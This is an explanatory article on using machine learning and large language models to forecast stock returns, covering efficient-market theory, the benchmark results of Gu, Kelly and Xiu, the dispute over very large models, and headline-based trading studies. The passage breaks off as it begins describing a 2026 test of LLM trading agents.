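# Forecasting stock prices with machine learning and its risks to financial stability: what regulators and economists have said

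## Stock forecasts, efficient markets and financial stability: the basic ideas

Stock-price forecasting means estimating how much a share's price will rise or fall over a future period. Investors have long based such estimates on company accounts, economic statistics and charts of past prices. Many now use machine learning, a family of methods in which a program finds statistical relationships in data instead of following rules written by a person. Some firms also let the program choose and place trades.

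Central banks, regulators and economists want to know whether better machine forecasts of prices make markets as a whole more accurate, more fragile, or both. A market is accurate when share prices are close to what the companies are worth on the best information available. It is fragile when modest bad news can set off a large fall. A market can be both, because prices can be accurate on most days and still fall sharply on rare occasions. Robin Lumsdaine, the economist who moderated the Atlanta Fed's 2026 conference panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, asked how to balance efficiency against potential volatility.

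### Some terms

A return is the percentage gain or loss on a share over a period, so a share that goes from $50 to $52 in a month has returned 4%. Most models forecast returns instead of prices. A signal is a number that an investor computes from data to try to predict a return, such as, in a simple case, the share's gain over the past year. Volatility is the size of the swings in returns, so a share that typically moves 3% in a day is more volatile than one that typically moves 0.5%.

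Liquidity is the ease of trading quickly without moving the price much. An investor can sell $1 million of shares in one of the largest American companies within seconds at close to the last price, while the same order in a tiny company might push the price down by several per cent. Market makers are firms that supply liquidity by standing ready both to buy and to sell. One might buy a share at $20.00, sell it at $20.02 and keep the two-cent difference.

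Leverage is investing with borrowed money, and investors measure it as assets divided by their own capital. A fund that buys $50 million of shares with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans has a leverage of five. A 10% fall in those shares costs the fund $5 million, half of its own money.

### What an efficient market is

Economists judge stock forecasts against the efficient market hypothesis, which the Chicago economist Eugene Fama put in its standard form. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He was interested in how an economy allocates capital. Companies decide what to build, and investors decide whom to fund, partly by looking at share prices.

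The hypothesis comes in three forms, which differ in what counts as available information.

- In the weak form, prices reflect everything that past prices and returns could reveal.
- In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits.
- In the strong form, they reflect private information too, including what company insiders know.

A program that made abnormal profits from past prices alone would contradict the weak, semi-strong and strong forms of the efficient market hypothesis. If it also needed company filings to make those profits, its success would be consistent with the weak form.

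Fama did not expect the hypothesis to be literally true. He called it "an extreme null hypothesis", meaning a baseline that researchers try to reject. In 1970 he found no important evidence against the first two forms and only limited evidence against the strong one. He also noted that disagreement among investors makes a market inefficient only if some of them can consistently make better evaluations of the available information than those reflected in market prices. Developers of forecasting models hope to do this.

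In his mathematical version, *r* is a share's return over the next period, Φ is the information available today, and E(*r* | Φ) is the return that investors require for holding the share, given that information. In an efficient market the surprise, *r* − E(*r* | Φ), averages zero whatever Φ contains, so no trading system that uses only Φ can be expected to beat the required return. John Cochrane, another finance economist, adds in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that a crash nobody foresaw is not evidence against efficiency, because the hypothesis implies that price movements are hard to foresee. Steady profits without risk would be evidence against it.

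### Payment for risk, or a pricing mistake?

Nobody can observe the required return, so a record of high returns cannot by itself show that a model has found underpriced shares. Suppose a model picks shares in small, indebted companies, and these return 12% a year while the market returns 8%. The market may have underpriced them. But if such companies tend to fail in recessions, when investors most need their money, the extra four percentage points may just be what investors require to hold the shares.

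In *Efficient Capital Markets*, his second review of the subject, Fama (1991) described the joint-hypothesis problem: market efficiency can be tested only together with a model of what returns ought to be. When a test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Fama thought precise conclusions about the degree of efficiency would probably stay out of reach.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), written when Fama shared the Nobel prize in economics with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, expresses the problem in one equation. If traders have taken every riskless profit, an asset's price is *P* = E(*m* × *X*), the expected value of what the asset will pay (*X*) multiplied by a weight (*m*) that is larger in hard times, when an extra dollar is worth more. Over a day or two *m* is close to 1, so today's price is roughly tomorrow's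 expected price and changes should be unpredictable. Over several years *m* can change a lot, and the returns that investors require change with it. A forecast that works a few days ahead is therefore better evidence of mispricing than one that works over years.

A few cases need no theory of *m*. Two assets with identical payoffs should have the same price, but the Academy cites work by Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora on shares of Royal Dutch Shell that traded at different prices in different countries. Such gaps occur where something stops traders from closing them, so they are weak evidence about ordinary shares.

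By 1991 researchers had found evidence that stock returns were partly predictable, but they disagreed about why. Fama reported estimates that the predictable part of returns was a small share of their variance over days, weeks and months but as much as 40% over two to ten years. He leaned towards explaining this as a rational response to business conditions, while Shiller's work suggested that prices swing too much for standard theory to explain. Fama also warned that some of the patterns might be due to chance in the samples studied. He and Kenneth French had found that American share returns tended to reverse over three to five years in data from 1926 to 1985, but the pattern was no longer strong when they excluded the years before 1941. The warning applies more strongly to machine-learning models, which search through far more patterns than those researchers did.

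### Why some predictability must remain

In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz published a different, logical objection to perfect efficiency. If prices contained all information, traders could get it from the price for free, so they would all stop paying for research. But then prices would no longer reflect new research, and anyone who bought some would make money from it, so that situation could not last either.

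Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, modelled how a market settles when information costs money. A share's payoff has two parts, one that a trader can learn by paying a cost *c* and one that nobody can learn. Traders who pay bid the price up when the news is good. Traders who do not pay try to infer the news from the price, but they can do so only imperfectly, because the supply of shares also varies at random and a high price might only mean that few shares are for sale. As more traders buy the research, the price reflects more of it and the advantage of buying it shrinks. Traders stop switching between buying and not buying when the research is worth just what it costs, a result Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

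Their solution also gives the size of the gap. Rearranged, it puts the share of the learnable variation that the price fails to capture at

(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* is the traders' aversion to risk and *n* is the variance of the learnable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. Take *ac* = 0.05 and *n* = 1, so that research can reveal half of the uncertainty. The price then misses about 10.5% of what research could reveal. Halve the cost and it misses about 5.1%. The amount of random supply does not appear in the formula at all, which is surprising. More noise hides the informed traders better, their profits rise, and just enough newcomers buy research to cancel the effect.

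In these terms, machine learning mainly lowers *c*. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, said on the Atlanta Fed panel that AI lowers the cost of producing financial information, which should make prices more informative. The theory thus implies that cheaper research makes prices less predictable, but some predictability remains as long as data, computing power and skilled staff still cost money. Fama accepted this in 1991, calling the extreme version of efficiency "surely false" and describing a more sensible one, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Foucault had a reservation about whether prices would become more informative, though. Programs that mine market data rely on other people's research, and may discourage it by reducing its profits.

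In the 1980 model, cheap research can make prices more accurate and trading thinner at the same time. When research is so cheap that nearly everyone buys it, traders hold nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade with one another. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that markets whose prices reveal a lot of information will be very thin. This early result bears on fragility, but it would be a stretch to call it a prediction of crashes, because the model has no borrowed money or market makers and its results were proved only for one convenient set of assumptions about risk and probability.

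### Three kinds of automated trading

Algorithmic trading is any trading in which a computer program sets the timing, price or size of orders. Much of it involves no machine learning. In rule-based trading, a person writes every rule the program follows, such as selling 500 shares each minute until a pension fund's order is complete, or buying whenever a share's 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average. Such a program can still do damage, but anyone who can read the code can predict how it will respond to a given price.

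A machine-learning trading model learns from data how to forecast prices or make trading decisions. Developers choose the data, the type of model and the goal, and the program itself then computes the weights for hundreds of signals. In reinforcement learning, the program makes no separate forecast and learns what to do by trial and error, from rewards such as trading profit. Reading the code of such a model reveals little about its next trade. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel that he and his colleagues could easily describe what the learning algorithms in their market experiments did, but found it very difficult to predict or explain.

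AI trading agents are systems, usually built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), that plan and carry out trading steps with little human involvement. Hariom Tatsat of Barclays outlined one research design to the same panel. One agent collects company data and news, another develops ideas from them, a third decides what to trade and how much, a fourth checks the risk, and a "fund manager" agent executes the order. Tatsat called the design ambitious but said that firms were adopting more of its parts as the models improved. He also pointed out that older predictive models give the same result each time they are run, which helped people in finance trust them, while language models often give different results. Supervisors have begun to look at agents in particular. The Bank of England has examined what could happen when many of them respond to similar information, according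 to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Firms mix these techniques. A fund may use a machine-learning model to make its forecast and a rule-based program to execute the order, so it can be hard to tell which algorithm was responsible for a bad day in the market.

### When a loss becomes a financial stability problem

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep providing credit, payments and insurance through a shock. Share prices often fall, and most falls harm only the people who own the shares. If savers without debts lose 20% on their shares, they are poorer, but nobody can force them to sell, and banks keep operating normally.

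Borrowing can turn a market loss into a financial stability problem. When a leveraged fund loses money, its lenders may demand repayment or more collateral. The fund then has to sell whatever it can, which pushes prices down for other funds in the same position. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described how, in a severe stress, such selling could amplify price moves, stop markets from working properly and carry losses back to the banks that finance the funds. It also described a recent, much milder case, in which hedge funds cutting their borrowing had apparently helped to push up the yields on French government bonds, lowering the bonds' prices. There was little spillover into other markets, British government bonds traded normally and the UK financial system stayed resilient, so this was a market loss with some amplification but not a financial stability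 problem. The question for machine learning is whether it makes such losses more likely to develop into a financial stability problem.

A separate worry, that shares in AI companies are overpriced, has had more attention in 2026. The Bank of England wrote in its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that valuations had become more stretched on some measures and rested on highly uncertain earnings forecasts. The worry extends to debt, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. This worry is about what AI companies will earn, and it would be just as serious if people placed every trade. It overlaps with the risks of machine-learning forecasts only if AI shares fall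 sharply, when leverage and crowded positions could deepen the fall and trading programs might be among the sellers.

### The authorities

About a dozen public bodies have published most of the official thinking on machine learning in markets. Some can write binding rules, while others can only do research and make recommendations. In Britain these bodies overlap, because the chief executive of the FCA, which regulates trading firms, also sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee.

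| Authority | What it does |
|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies; it recommends policy but cannot impose it |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Lends to governments in difficulty and reviews the health of its members' financial systems |
| Bank for International Settlements (BIS) | Acts as a bank for central banks and publishes research on money and markets |
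| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | Sets international standards for the regulators of securities markets |
| Bank of England | Serves as the UK's central bank and supervises its banks and insurers |
| Financial Policy Committee (FPC) | Looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them, as a committee of the Bank of England |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Regulates the conduct of UK financial firms and markets |
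| European Central Bank (ECB) | Runs monetary policy for the euro area and directly supervises its largest banks |
| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole and issues warnings and recommendations |
| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Drafts detailed EU rules for securities markets and coordinates national regulators |
| Federal Reserve | Serves as the US central bank and supervises many of the country's banks |
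| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulates US stock markets, brokers and investment funds |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Regulates US markets in futures and many other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else |

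## How machine-learning models forecast returns, and how accurate they are

How much machine learning can affect a market depends partly on how accurately it forecasts returns. In the most influential test so far, the best model explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in monthly returns on individual American shares. Even so, a simulated portfolio based on such forecasts earned more than twice as much return per unit of risk as one based on an older method.

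### From company data to a portfolio

A typical study starts from a large table in which each row represents one company in one month. The columns hold signals that an investor could have computed at the end of that month, such as the company's size, its profits relative to its share price and the share's gain over the past year. Researchers often add economy-wide figures, such as interest rates. The last column holds the return over the following month, which the model has to forecast.

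A company may publish its December accounts in March. If a researcher enters them in this table under December, the model gets information that no investor had at the time, and its forecasts look more accurate in testing than they are. Researchers call this error look-ahead bias.

Researchers next divide the table by date. They fit the model on the earliest years, use the following years to choose its settings, such as how complex it may become, and test it on the last years. The test results are called out-of-sample because those years played no part in fitting the model. A random split would not work, because shares move together. A model fitted on the returns of half of all shares in October 1987, when the market crashed, could easily "forecast" the other half.

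To turn forecasts into trades, researchers rank shares each month by forecast return. They buy the top tenth and sell the bottom tenth short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return to the lender. If the top group gains 1.5% and the bottom group loses 0.5%, the portfolio earns 2%. If every share had done ten percentage points worse that month, the top group would have lost 8.5% and the bottom group 10.5%, and the portfolio would still have earned 2%. Its profits therefore depend on predicting which shares will do better than others, and hardly at all on predicting the market as a whole.

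The model is often a set of regression trees or a neural network. A regression tree sorts past cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company is small and, if so, whether its shares rose over the past year. The forecast for a new case is the average return of the past cases with the same answers. A single tree gives crude forecasts, so researchers combine hundreds of them. A random forest averages the forecasts of trees fitted to different random samples of the data. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees easily capture interactions between variables, such as when a past price rise helps predict returns for small companies but not for large ones.

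A neural network passes the signals through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple curve or cut-off to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the forecast errors. A network with more layers can represent more complex patterns.

Researchers who forecast returns with neural networks usually keep the network shallow, penalise large weights and stop the training early. Networks with dozens of layers do well in image recognition because a photograph contains nearly everything needed to identify its subject, but a share's return next month depends mostly on news that has not happened yet. In data this noisy, most elaborate patterns are accidents that will not recur, and a deep network easily fits them. The data are also more limited than the number of observations suggests, because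 sixty years contain only 720 months and the thousands of shares in any one month respond to many of the same events.

### The test by Gu, Kelly and Xiu

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), on which most later work builds, compares the main methods on the same data, covering nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016. For each share, the models used 920 signals: 94 characteristics, each of those characteristics combined with each of eight economic variables, and 74 industry labels. The study fitted the models on the first 18 years, tuned them on the next 12 and tested them on the last 30, refitting them once a year to include new data.

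Their measure of accuracy was the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(*r* − *f*)² / Σ(*r* − *b*)²

Here *r* is the actual return, *f* the model's forecast and *b* a simple benchmark forecast, and the sums run over every share and month in the test years. A perfect model scores 100%, a model that only matches the benchmark scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. Gu and colleagues used a forecast of zero as the benchmark, because a single share's past average return is so erratic that it forecasts worse than zero does. Using those averages instead would have raised every method's score by about three percentage points.

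| Method | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all 920 signals | −3.46% |
| Ordinary regression on three signals (size, value and past return) | 0.16% |
| Regression with a penalty that drops weak signals | 0.11% |
| Regression on a few combinations of the signals | 0.26–0.27% |
| Random forest | 0.33% |
| Boosted trees | 0.34% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33% |
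| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 0.36% |

Ordinary regression with every signal did far worse than forecasting zero, because it fitted the noise. Decision trees and neural networks did best, which Gu and colleagues attributed to interactions between signals that the other methods missed. Adding layers to the networks stopped helping after three. The most important signals were largely the same across all the methods and were versions of momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning), liquidity and volatility.

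Gu and colleagues compared profits using the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility. An investment that earns six percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate, with a volatility of 15%, has a ratio of 0.40. They used a four-layer network to build a portfolio that bought the top tenth of shares and sold the bottom tenth, with more money in larger companies. Its annual ratio was 1.35, against 0.61 for the same portfolio based on the three-signal regression. With equal amounts in every share, the network's ratio rose to 2.45, but that version relies heavily on tiny companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. They also used the networks to decide how much to invest in the S&P 500 index each month, which gave a ratio of 0.77, against 0.51 for holding the index.

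Later researchers have mostly confirmed that flexible models forecast better than linear ones. Kapetanios and Kempf (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling for Asset Pricing*, found that their deep neural network beat every linear benchmark out-of-sample. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded that the progress in prediction is real. They found much less evidence that this progress produces lasting profit after trading costs, and no evidence that any general method does so in all market conditions.

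### Why a tiny R² can be worth a lot

Suppose a share's monthly volatility is 10% and a model forecasts its returns with an R² of 0.4%. The forecastable part of the return then has a volatility of 10% × √0.004, or about 0.63%, which is too small to notice in any one share's returns. But across thousands of such shares, if the forecasts follow a bell curve, the top tenth of forecasts average about 2.2 percentage points a month more than the bottom tenth.

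For a single asset, an investor can convert R² directly into a Sharpe ratio. Let the asset's return above the risk-free rate be a constant average *μ*, plus a part *x* that the model can forecast, plus noise *e*. The investor holds more when the forecast *μ* + *x* is high and less when it is low. If the size of the position is proportional to the forecast, the squared Sharpe ratio averages (*μ*² + var *x*) / var *e*. Divide the top and bottom by the total variance of the return, and this becomes

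(*s*² + R²) / (1 − R²)

where *s* is the Sharpe ratio per period of simply holding the asset. Gu and colleagues took the formula from the economists John Campbell and Samuel Thompson.

An asset with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.40, close to the long-run figure for stock markets, has a monthly ratio of 0.40 / √12 = 0.115, so *s*² is 0.0133. With a monthly R² of 0.5%, the formula gives 0.0183 / 0.995 = 0.0184. The square root is the new Sharpe ratio, 0.136 a month or about 0.47 a year. The forecast raises the return for a given amount of risk by more than a sixth, even though it leaves 99.5% of the variation unexplained, because *s*² is so small over one month that an R² of 0.5% is large relative to it. The formula assumes that the forecasts are unbiased and that trading is free.

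Stock pickers gain much more because they can make many bets at once. Suppose a bet on one share would return zero on average without the model's forecasts, and the model's monthly R² is 0.4%. The formula gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.22, too low to interest most investors. Forty such bets have forty times the expected profit of one. If they are independent, their gains and losses partly cancel and the volatility is only √40 times as large, so the combined ratio is 0.22 × √40, or about 1.4.

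Real bets are never fully independent, and even a little correlation limits the benefit of making more of them. If the profits on each pair of bets have a correlation of 0.05, forty bets reach a ratio of only 0.81. A thousand bets reach 0.97, and the ratio can't exceed 0.98 however many more are added. A model therefore earns most when its errors on different shares are only weakly correlated, and it is much riskier than its R² suggests if it makes the same mistake on hundreds of shares at once.

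### The dispute over very large models

With 920 signals and 32 units in the first layer, the networks in the 2020 test had 29,440 weights in that layer alone. But they learned from millions of monthly returns, so the data still far outnumbered the weights. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) made the much bolder claim that models with more parameters (numbers that the program sets during training) than observations forecast the stock market better than simple ones.

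Statisticians have traditionally advised the opposite, as have many investors who trade on computer models. Bloomberg's *AQR's 'Hard to Believe' Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) described a backlash from Wall Street and leading academics. By then at least six papers had challenged the finding, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025). Bryan Kelly, who also co-wrote the 2020 study, works at both Yale and AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that trades on quantitative models.

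The argument for large models starts from the fact that nobody knows the true relationship between signals and returns. According to Kelly's lecture slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, a model with few parameters gives steady forecasts but can only roughly represent that relationship, while adding parameters lets the model represent it more closely but may make its forecasts erratic.

Forecast error is greatest when the number of parameters is about equal to the number of observations. In the smallest possible case, a model has one past month, in which the market returned 4%, and one signal, which stood at 0.1. To fit that month exactly, the model must give the signal a weight of 40, and if the signal then rises to 1, the forecast is an absurd 40%. If the model instead has 100 signals, all at 0.1, countless sets of weights fit the month exactly, and the program picks the set with the smallest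 weights, 0.4 on each signal. If one signal then rises to 1, the forecast rises by only 0.36 percentage points. Past the peak in error, adding parameters makes the forecasts less sensitive to a change in any one signal. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent, because the forecast error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again.

Kelly and his co-authors proved that, under their assumptions, the expected return and Sharpe ratio of a strategy based on the forecasts both keep rising as the model grows. In his slides, Kelly advises analysts choosing the number of parameters, P, to "use the largest P you can compute". R² does not follow the same pattern because it depends on squared errors, and a forecast that usually has the right sign but is far too large makes money despite its large errors.

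They tested the theory on the monthly return of the American stock market from 1926 to 2020, with 15 standard predictors such as dividend yields, interest rates and the previous month's return. To make the model as large as they liked, they created random features. Each feature takes a random weighted sum of the 15 predictors and passes it through a sine or cosine wave, and the model then fits one weight per feature. The largest model had 12,000 features and learned from only the latest 12 months, so it had 1,000 parameters for each observation. A strategy that used its forecasts to decide how much to invest in the market had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Most of this was profit that simply holding the market would not have given, with a t-statistic of 2.9. (Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 as a sign that a result is not just luck.)

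*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) finds that, in the same data, the benefits of adding parameters stop at about 50 parameters per observation, or 600 features with 12 months of data.

### Nagel's objection

The result is surprising because the model used only 12 months of data. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, and researchers have generally needed decades of data to find any link between them and returns. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that the model had found no such link.

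The argument relies on the algebraic fact that, in any regression of this kind with more parameters than observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns in the training data. The weight on each past month's return depends on how closely that month's predictors resemble today's. The returns themselves don't affect the weights.

Three past months are enough to show how this works. Suppose the dividend yield is 2.0% today and was 2.1% one month ago, 2.3% two months ago and 2.6% three months ago. Last month is the most similar to today, so it gets the largest weight. The weights and returns here are made up:

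| Past month | Market return | Weight | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month ago | +3% | 0.20 | +0.6% |
| Two months ago | −1% | 0.10 | −0.1% |
| Three months ago | +2% | 0.05 | +0.1% |
| Forecast for next month | | | +0.6% |

Because the predictors change slowly, the most recent months are nearly always the most similar to the present. The forecast is therefore high after the market rises and low after it falls, as in a momentum strategy. When the predictors become more volatile, every past month is less similar to the present, so all the weights shrink. If the weights halved, the forecast would drop to +0.3% and the strategy would invest less. Nagel calls the result a "volatility-timed momentum strategy".

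If good months instead tended to precede bad ones, the model would still have the same predictors and weights. It would therefore forecast a rise after a strong month, even though a fall would be likely.

Nagel added an artificial pattern of reversals to the actual market returns and trained the large model on the altered data. The model kept buying after rises and did worse than the market. In another test, he scrambled the 15 predictors in a way that removed most of their information about returns but preserved their slow movement and their calm and volatile periods. The abnormal profits were nearly the same as before. The two results are strong evidence against the idea that the model had learned how the predictors and returns are related.

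Nagel also devised a simple rule by hand. It takes the past 12 returns, gives them steadily declining weights and scales the total down when the predictors are volatile. On the original data, the rule had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model in his version of the test. After he controlled for the rule's returns, about two-thirds of the large model's abnormal profit disappeared, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kelly and his co-authors had noted that their model cut its investment before recessions, and they interpreted this as something it had learned. Nagel attributes it to the predictors, which tend to become more volatile around those times. Nearly all the gains came before the 1970s, so the strategy is of little use to investors today even if the original interpretation is right.

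Other critics reached similar conclusions. The original model includes a penalty on large weights, which the researcher can set high or low. Either way, the forecast is an average of the past 12 returns. Nagel studied the version with almost no penalty, in which recent months count for more. Elmore and Strauss (2025) showed that with a high penalty, the forecasts have a 97.5% correlation with the plain average.

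Nagel's paper also describes two criticisms of the original performance measurements. Jonathan Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random sets of features, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic found that when he averaged the forecasts across the random sets before measuring performance, larger models no longer did better. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging hundreds of small models in effect produces one large model, so Buncic's small models were complex after all. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim that larger models do better harder to test, because a small model that does well can then count as evidence for large ones.

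### Is there anything to learn?

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further than Nagel in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. They found that a large model's error would still show a double descent if the predictors contained no information at all. A model with as many parameters as observations fits the noise and makes extreme forecasts, and adding more parameters shrinks those forecasts back towards the average. The error falls even though the model has learned nothing, so the falling error that seems to favour large models is not evidence that there is anything to forecast.

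Guo and colleagues found that the large models failed to beat the historical average return in the market data. The original test had left out the constant term that normally lets a regression account for the average, and had not centred the features around zero. Guo and colleagues argue that the features therefore tracked the average by accident. When they centred the features, the forecasting power vanished. They also questioned measuring complexity by counting parameters. By a standard statistical measure, a model with 1,000 features and a very large penalty has only one effective parameter, compared with 16 for an ordinary regression on 15 predictors.

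Kelly and Malamud (2025) defended the original work in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. They wrote that the challenges "ultimately have little bearing" on its theory or findings, but offer a chance to better understand complex models, including how they learn from small samples. Like Guo and colleagues, they distinguished a model's number of parameters from its effective complexity. Kelly also reported in his slides that larger models had higher Sharpe ratios in foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. These results make a fluke in one data set less likely, but they do not settle the argument with Nagel, because a momentum rule could have produced them wherever momentum was profitable.

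Their most interesting reply concerns what a poor test result means. In Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, the authors start from the observation that a large model fitted to few data makes errors for two reasons. Some of the variation in returns is pure noise, and some of it follows a pattern that the model has too little data to learn. An ordinary R² lumps these together. They derived a number *L*, which depends only on the signals and the type of model, for the least damage that limited data must do. The R² of someone who knew the true pattern would then be at least

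(R² + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

where R² is the model's actual out-of-sample score. If the score is −10% and *L* is 0.40, the true predictability is at least 0.30 / 1.40, or about 21%. If returns were completely unpredictable, the model should score about −*L*, here −40%, and the formula would give zero. In effect the method checks whether the model did less badly than it would have done on pure noise.

Chen and colleagues had a negative R² when they tested forecasts of monthly American stock market returns, but they calculated that the true predictability was at least 20%. The best existing models achieve 1% to 2%. By the Sharpe ratio formula above, an investor who could exploit an R² of 20% in an asset with a ratio of 0.40 would raise the ratio to about 1.8, which standard theories of risk cannot easily explain. Nobody can do this at present, and the result implies that there may never be enough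 data to learn much of the pattern. For unexpected changes in the Treasury bill rate, their bound implied an R² of 10%, and a more flexible model achieved it.

The 20% figure for the stock market deserves more caution because its derivation assumes that the noise in returns is constant in size and unrelated to the signals. Stock markets go through calm and turbulent periods, which some of these signals track. Guo and colleagues studied much the same predictors and concluded that they contain no usable information. Their theory makes similar simplifying assumptions, but a direct comparison with the historical average also supports their conclusion. Until a model captures a good part of the supposed 20%, the lower estimates are the safer guide to what machine learning can do with these data.

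Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, took a position between the two camps. He calculated how heavily a random-feature model must penalize large weights before it can beat a forecast of zero. Below a certain penalty, it cannot do so however strong the signal is, and a weaker signal requires a heavier penalty. If the link between predictors and returns weakens after training, as it often does in finance, the model needs a still heavier penalty, and extra features worsen the loss of accuracy. With the penalty chosen this way, portfolios based on his market forecasts did substantially better than ones based on a short-term reversal rule, which bets against recent price moves. Random features may therefore have some value in forecasting the market, but only with a strong penalty, which the most striking version of the 2024 result lacked.

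Most of this dispute is about forecasting the market as a whole from a few months of data, which is a different problem from choosing among thousands of shares. Kelly's slides describe tests on American shares from 1963 to 2021 in which models built from thousands of combinations of 130 company characteristics outperformed the standard small models. Nagel thinks his objection partly applies to choosing shares. With only 12 months of data, the past case most similar to a company today is usually the same company a month or two ago, so the forecast again turns into momentum. But a model that can also compare the company with thousands of others may need fewer years to learn real patterns, and Gu and colleagues gave theirs at least 18 years of data.

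## Forecasting from news with language models

The forecasting models described so far work on numbers, but much of the news that moves share prices is text, such as headlines, company filings and transcripts of calls with investors. Older programs scored such text by counting positive and negative words. A large language model (LLM), which learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, can classify a headline as good or bad for a company without any training on share prices.

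### From a headline to a position

Take an invented company, Harlow Foods, whose shares close at $40 on Monday. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday a news service publishes the headline "Harlow Foods recalls infant formula in twelve states". A trading program sends the headline to an LLM and asks whether it is good or bad for Harlow's share price in the short term. The model can answer YES for good news, NO for bad news or UNKNOWN. It answers NO, and the program records a score of −1. (YES would count as 1 and UNKNOWN as 0.)

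By the time the market opens, other traders have read the news too, and the first trade is at $39.20. The program misses that 2% fall and makes money only if the price keeps falling. Suppose it sells $1 million of shares short that morning, split equally among 20 companies with bad news. It borrows about 1,275 Harlow shares and sells them for $50,000. If it buys them back at the close for $39.10 each, it earns about $128 before costs. It also buys $1 million of shares in companies with good news, to offset moves in the whole market.

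### The ChatGPT headline study

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) applied this method to about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. Their version of GPT-4 was trained on text up to September 2021, before the test period began.

One headline from December 2023 reported that the insurer Cigna had given up its pursuit of Humana and planned to buy back its own shares. A commercial scoring tool rated this as good for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

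GPT-4's scores usually matched the market's first reaction. For news published overnight, a portfolio that bought on good news and sold short on bad would have gained on 93% of days, but only if it had traded before the news came out. A portfolio that traded from the opening price gained on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 before costs. Most of the profit came from the short positions, which earned 0.26% a day, compared with 0.08% for the purchases. Prices kept moving in the predicted direction for about two days.

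The effect was much stronger for small companies. Their shares returned about 0.98 percentage points more over the next trading day after a good headline than after a bad one, compared with 0.17 points for other companies. Among the largest third of companies, prices did not keep falling after bad news.

How far prices continued to move also depended on the type of news. They moved a further 0.26% in the direction of GPT-4's score after reports of share dealing by company insiders, 0.22% after dividend announcements and 0.34% after presentations at healthcare conferences. Lopez-Lira and Tang found no significant further movement after earnings reports, partnership announcements or clinical trial results. They suggest that investors are slow to absorb news that takes complex reasoning to interpret. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because dividend announcements are simple and the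 weaker GPT-3.5 handled them almost as well as GPT-4.

The strategy became less profitable as LLMs spread. Its Sharpe ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang had predicted such a decline with a theoretical model. In their model, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's, an advantage shrinks as more traders share it. The timing of the decline is consistent with their model, but other market conditions changed over the same years.

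The later figures are also imprecise. A Sharpe ratio *S* measured over *T* years has a t-statistic of roughly *S* × √*T*. A ratio of 1.22 over five months gives a t-statistic of about 0.8, so the true profit in 2024 could have been zero even before trading costs. Trading costs of 0.2% per round trip would have eliminated the profit over the whole period.

### Results with newer models

Newer models have done no better in a test on large companies. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models from four vendors trade shares in 56 large American companies in simulation, with each model starting with $100,000. Every five trading days, a model received prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per company, and chose what to buy and sell. Wang ran the simulation 91 times in total, across 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026.

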